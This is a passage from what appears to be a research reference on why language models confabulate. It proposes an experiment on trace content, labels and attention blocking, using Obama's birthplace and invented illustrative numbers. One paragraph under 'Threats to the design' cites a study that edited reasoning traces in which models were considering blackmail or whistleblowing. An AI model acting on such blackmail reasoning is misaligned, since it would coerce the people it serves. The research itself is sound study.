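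Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Only methods that used outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a rate well above zero, about 20%. The uncertainty-based detectors missed 23% of expressed uncertainty and about 35% of each kind of hallucination. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, though individual methods differed widely.

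A semantic illusion does not prove that the model knew the answer. In the typical case, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the wordings, and Llama under only 13%. Suppose a model guesses among a few famous cities and is right 10% of the time. If its guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in ten wordings is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Requiring the right answer under most wordings would exclude many lucky guesses, but also some facts that the model has stored and seldom recalls.

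The test is even less informative about association, because rewording the question leaves Obama's link to Chicago in place. If a new wording produces "Honolulu", the earlier "Chicago" may have been an intrusion, a failure of selection or a bad guess. If no wording does, Obama may be so strongly linked to Chicago that the model always gives that answer, or the model may never have learned his birthplace. The labels also don't record which wrong answer the model gives, so a model that answers "Chicago" ten times gets the same label as one that names ten different wrong cities.

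### One experiment for people and models

*Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025), a thesis proposal, proposes an experiment for both people and language models. The experiment is inspired by the DRM task but replaces the word lists with questions that draw on long-term memory. The questions would contain ambiguous or misleading cues, so that a person has to check an answer before giving it. The researchers plan to measure people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and to give models parallel tasks.

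The proposal has no results yet. Testing long-term memory would avoid the main weakness of using DRM lists to test models, which can look back at the list. But the proposal's main prediction, that models will confabulate more when a prompt is vague, would not separate the three explanations, because a vague prompt provides fewer useful cues to the right answer, makes sources harder to check and leaves more room for guessing.

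### A combined design

The design below is original to this reference. It combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it. The example throughout is the question of Obama's birthplace, with Obama standing in for less famous people whose birthplaces a model sometimes gets wrong.

Researchers would choose a few hundred such people and find the false city most strongly linked to each. The links should range from weak to strong. The true birthplaces should be about equally rare in training text, and the false cities about equally common. Zhang and colleagues found that errors rise with the ratio of the common fact's frequency to the rare fact's, so that ratio should also be similar across the people chosen.

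The links should run from the text to the false city, because a model writes in that direction. *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories* supports this choice with human data from lists that each had three critical lures. False recognition rose with backward associative strength (from the list words to the lure) but did not correlate with forward strength (from the lure to the list words). This was true for individual lures as well as whole lists, which provides a precedent for predicting a particular false answer.

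One way to measure the links is to give the model a sentence about the person and ask for free associations. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) does this with single words. Another way, used by Sun and colleagues, is to compare how often an answer appears with and without a trigger in the prompt. Either way, the measurements must come from prompts outside the main experiment.

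Researchers should also check which birthplaces the model has stored, because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, only a stored fact can become easier to recall. If sentences about Hawaii helped just as much when the model had never stored the birthplace, they would be helping in some other way, such as inference.

#### Changing what the trace contains

The main manipulation would add four true sentences to a trace just before the model turns to the birthplace. In one condition the sentences are linked to Chicago, such as "His wife grew up on the South Side". In a second they are linked to Hawaii, and in a third to neither place, such as "He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009". A fourth condition uses dummy text of the same length instead, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Another manipulation would replace related sentences that the model wrote itself with dummy text.

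Half of the Chicago sentences should refer to the city only through places such as the South Side or Lake Michigan, to rule out simple repetition of its name.

#### Adding labels and warnings

To test the monitoring view, researchers need traces in which the model itself wrote something like "maybe Chicago". They add a correct reminder that this was only a guess before the model returns to the birthplace. The reminder should come well after the guess, because the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested rarely lost track of a word's source right away.

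A label can also change how much a model relies on a statement without restoring any lost information. In one test in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), a model adopted 93.8% of assertions labelled "Instruction", 70.8% of those labelled "Reference" and 13.0% of those labelled "Example". *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models relied more on assertions from documents than on those from users in 39 of 54 comparisons.

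To control for trust, the researchers could present the same statement and label in a new prompt as someone else's text. The model didn't guess the statement in this case, so it can't lose track of having guessed it, and any effect of the label must come from trust or something similar. A larger effect inside the trace would support the monitoring view.

The errors must also be hard enough that models sometimes fail to correct them. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own. But they corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test could not show whether the label affected correction.

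Researchers could give the model warnings based on those in the human experiments that *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* reviews. They would tell the model in advance that some cities are closely linked to a person without being the birthplace, and that it should avoid giving these as answers. In a separate condition, they would tell it to answer only if sure, to discourage guessing.

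Researchers could also ask the model whether it had recalled Chicago or guessed it. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model answered a question after reading a document, then reported whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Changing the model's stored internal states while keeping the words the same showed that the report depended on states carried over from answering. The same method could show whether those states contain any record of a guess.

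#### Blocking attention and searching the training text

If the Chicago sentences cause the error, hiding them from the rest of the trace should reduce it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stopped later text from attending to a chosen sentence in every layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from rewriting the sentence and letting the model continue, with an average correlation of 0.20 across 20 traces and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

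Their measure captures any change in the predicted words. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this does not show how the particular sentence the model wrote was affected. The relevant measure here is the probability of "Chicago" compared with that of another city. The researchers should block all four sentences at once, since any one of them might be enough on its own. They should also block four neutral sentences as a control.

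If the model's training text is open, researchers could then search it for the source of the link between Obama and Chicago. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training text. The model may be accurately recalling a false statement if the training text says that Obama was born in Chicago, but an intrusion is more likely if the text only mentions Obama and Chicago together often. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models also learn false facts from their own traces during later training, so a search of the original training text can miss the source.

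### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces with neutral sentences and 1,000 with Chicago sentences. All the numbers here are invented. Houston serves as a control because it is a large city with no close link to Obama. The table gives two possible results for the Chicago sentences:

| Answer | Neutral sentences | Chicago sentences, result A | Chicago sentences, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
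| Honolulu | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chicago | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Houston | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Other false cities | 12% | 4% | 18% |
| No answer | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| **All false answers** | **20%** | **20%** | **30%** |

Only result A suggests an intrusion, because "Chicago" becomes two and a half times as common while the other false cities become rarer. A count of all errors would miss this effect but show a clear one in result B. There, every false city, Chicago included, becomes one and a half times as common because the model has stopped declining to answer. Longer or more relevant text may have made it more likely to guess.

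A measure of the specific error compares Chicago with Houston in both conditions:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{Chicago} \mid \text{related})}{P(\text{Houston} \mid \text{related})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{Chicago} \mid \text{neutral})}{P(\text{Houston} \mid \text{neutral})}$$

Here "related" means the traces with Chicago sentences. $\Delta = \ln 15 - \ln 3 = 1.61$ in result A and $\ln 3 - \ln 3 = 0$ in result B.

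The estimate for one person is imprecise because Houston appears only 10 times in result A and 20 times with neutral sentences. The 95% interval around 1.61 runs from about 0.8 to 2.4. Using several control cities would narrow the interval. The better test is to calculate $\Delta$ for every person and see whether it rises with the link strength that the researchers measured beforehand.

### What each view predicts

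The table shows how each change should affect the rate of "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace if only one view is true:

| Change | Association | Lost source | Guess or failed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add sentences linked to Chicago | Rises, most where the link is strong | No direct effect | Rises no more than other false cities |
| Replace those sentences with dummy text | Falls | No direct effect | Falls no more than other false cities |
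| Add sentences linked to Hawaii | Falls | No direct effect | Guess: no change. Failed selection: may fall |
| Give a reminder that "Chicago" was a guess | Little change | Falls when the model returns to the birthplace | Little change |
| Warn about linked cities before the trace | May fall a little | Falls, mainly in later reuse | Little change |
| Tell the model to answer only if sure | Little change | Little change | Guess: falls with other false cities. Failed selection: little change |
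| Block attention to the Chicago sentences | Falls | No direct effect | No change |
| Ask again in a separate prompt | Often falls | Often falls | Guess: other cities may replace it. Failed selection: falls under some wordings |
| Search the training text | Obama and Chicago often appear together | No prediction | Guess: Chicago is a common birthplace |

The activation view would be hard to defend if $\Delta$ stayed near zero even for the strongest links. But the researchers would first have to show that the added sentences affected the model. They could ask the model where Obama taught law, which the Chicago sentences should make easier to answer. If the sentences helped with that question but did not make "Chicago" more common as a birthplace, the model would be using the word "born" to stop the association from affecting its answer.

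The monitoring view would fail if labelling the model's guesses as guesses made no difference to whether it reused them later, provided that the model responded to the same labels on other people's statements. The view would also be much less convincing if most false facts first appeared as flat assertions, with no earlier "maybe". A supporter could reply that the model mistook a guess for a memory before writing anything. Labels added afterwards can't test that version, so supporters would need to say in advance which version they mean.

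Result A would refute the strict form of the guessing and selection view, which holds that the content of the trace doesn't affect which false city appears. It would still be consistent with the looser form, which holds that the sentences simply raise Chicago's score.

Several results would not tell the three explanations apart. A correct answer in a separate prompt and an error late in the trace are each equally consistent with an intrusion, a lost source and a failure of selection. Equal rates of "Chicago" in every condition would be evidence against an effect of the trace but not against an effect of Obama's name.

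### Threats to the design

#### Edited traces are unnatural

A model may ignore sentences that it would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which models were considering blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had little effect on the final decision. The effects were much larger when the model had generated a sentence with the intended meaning itself at that point. In the blackmail traces, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. A null result from handwritten sentences about Chicago would therefore be weak evidence against activation.

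The remedy is to let the model continue many times from the same point and sort the continuations by what they mention. The comparison is still fair because the text before that point is identical in every run, so only chance decides whether the model mentions Chicago. If the traces already differed before that point, something earlier could have caused both the digression and the error.

If a sentence is removed, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to resample before the content stops returning, then measure its effect using only traces where it is absent. That selection would be risky in this design, because a trace that never returns to Chicago is also less likely to end with Chicago for reasons unrelated to the removal. Asking for the birthplace soon after the removal would give the model less chance to repeat the content, but would miss slower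 effects.

Other sentences in the trace may also contradict an edit. In an example from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers changed a trace to list one file as unlocked. Another part of the trace still listed a different file as the only unlocked one, and the model acted on that part. Anyone who replaces "maybe Chicago" has to change every later sentence that depends on it.

#### Association partly restates frequency

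A famous city appears with almost everyone more often than an obscure one does, so a simple count of shared documents partly measures fame. A common correction divides the observed overlap by the overlap one would expect by chance:

$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{P(\text{person and city})}{P(\text{person})\,P(\text{city})}$$

This measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), has the opposite fault of exaggerating links to rarely mentioned places. Suppose Obama appears in one document in 10,000 overall, in one of every 100 that mention Chicago, and in one of only two that mention a certain village. The PMI is 4.6 for Chicago but 8.5 for the village. The researchers should therefore exclude very rarely mentioned cities and match the remaining cities for frequency.

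Obscure people are also a poor choice. In Ni and colleagues' basketball questions, the typical wrong birthplace appeared with the player in just one Wikipedia article, so there was hardly any association to measure. Comparing versions of the same question with different added sentences avoids most of these problems, because the fame of the person and the city stays the same. Frequency can still distort comparisons between people with strong links and people with weak ones.

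#### More than one view can be true

In people, activation seems to bring a false word to mind and a failure of monitoring lets it through. If models work the same way, the rate of "Chicago" in the final answer is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{Chicago in the answer}) = P(\text{Chicago comes up}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{comes up})$$

Here "comes up" means that the trace suggests Chicago as the birthplace. These invented numbers extend result A:

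| Condition | Comes up | Kept if it comes up | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Chicago sentences | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Chicago sentences and a reminder | 25% | 24% | 6% |

With the reminder, Chicago came up just as often in the trace, but the model dropped it more often. Someone who read only the final answers might conclude that the reminder had cancelled the association. Guessing could account for some of the 10% seen with neutral sentences, and telling the model to answer only if sure would help to show how much.
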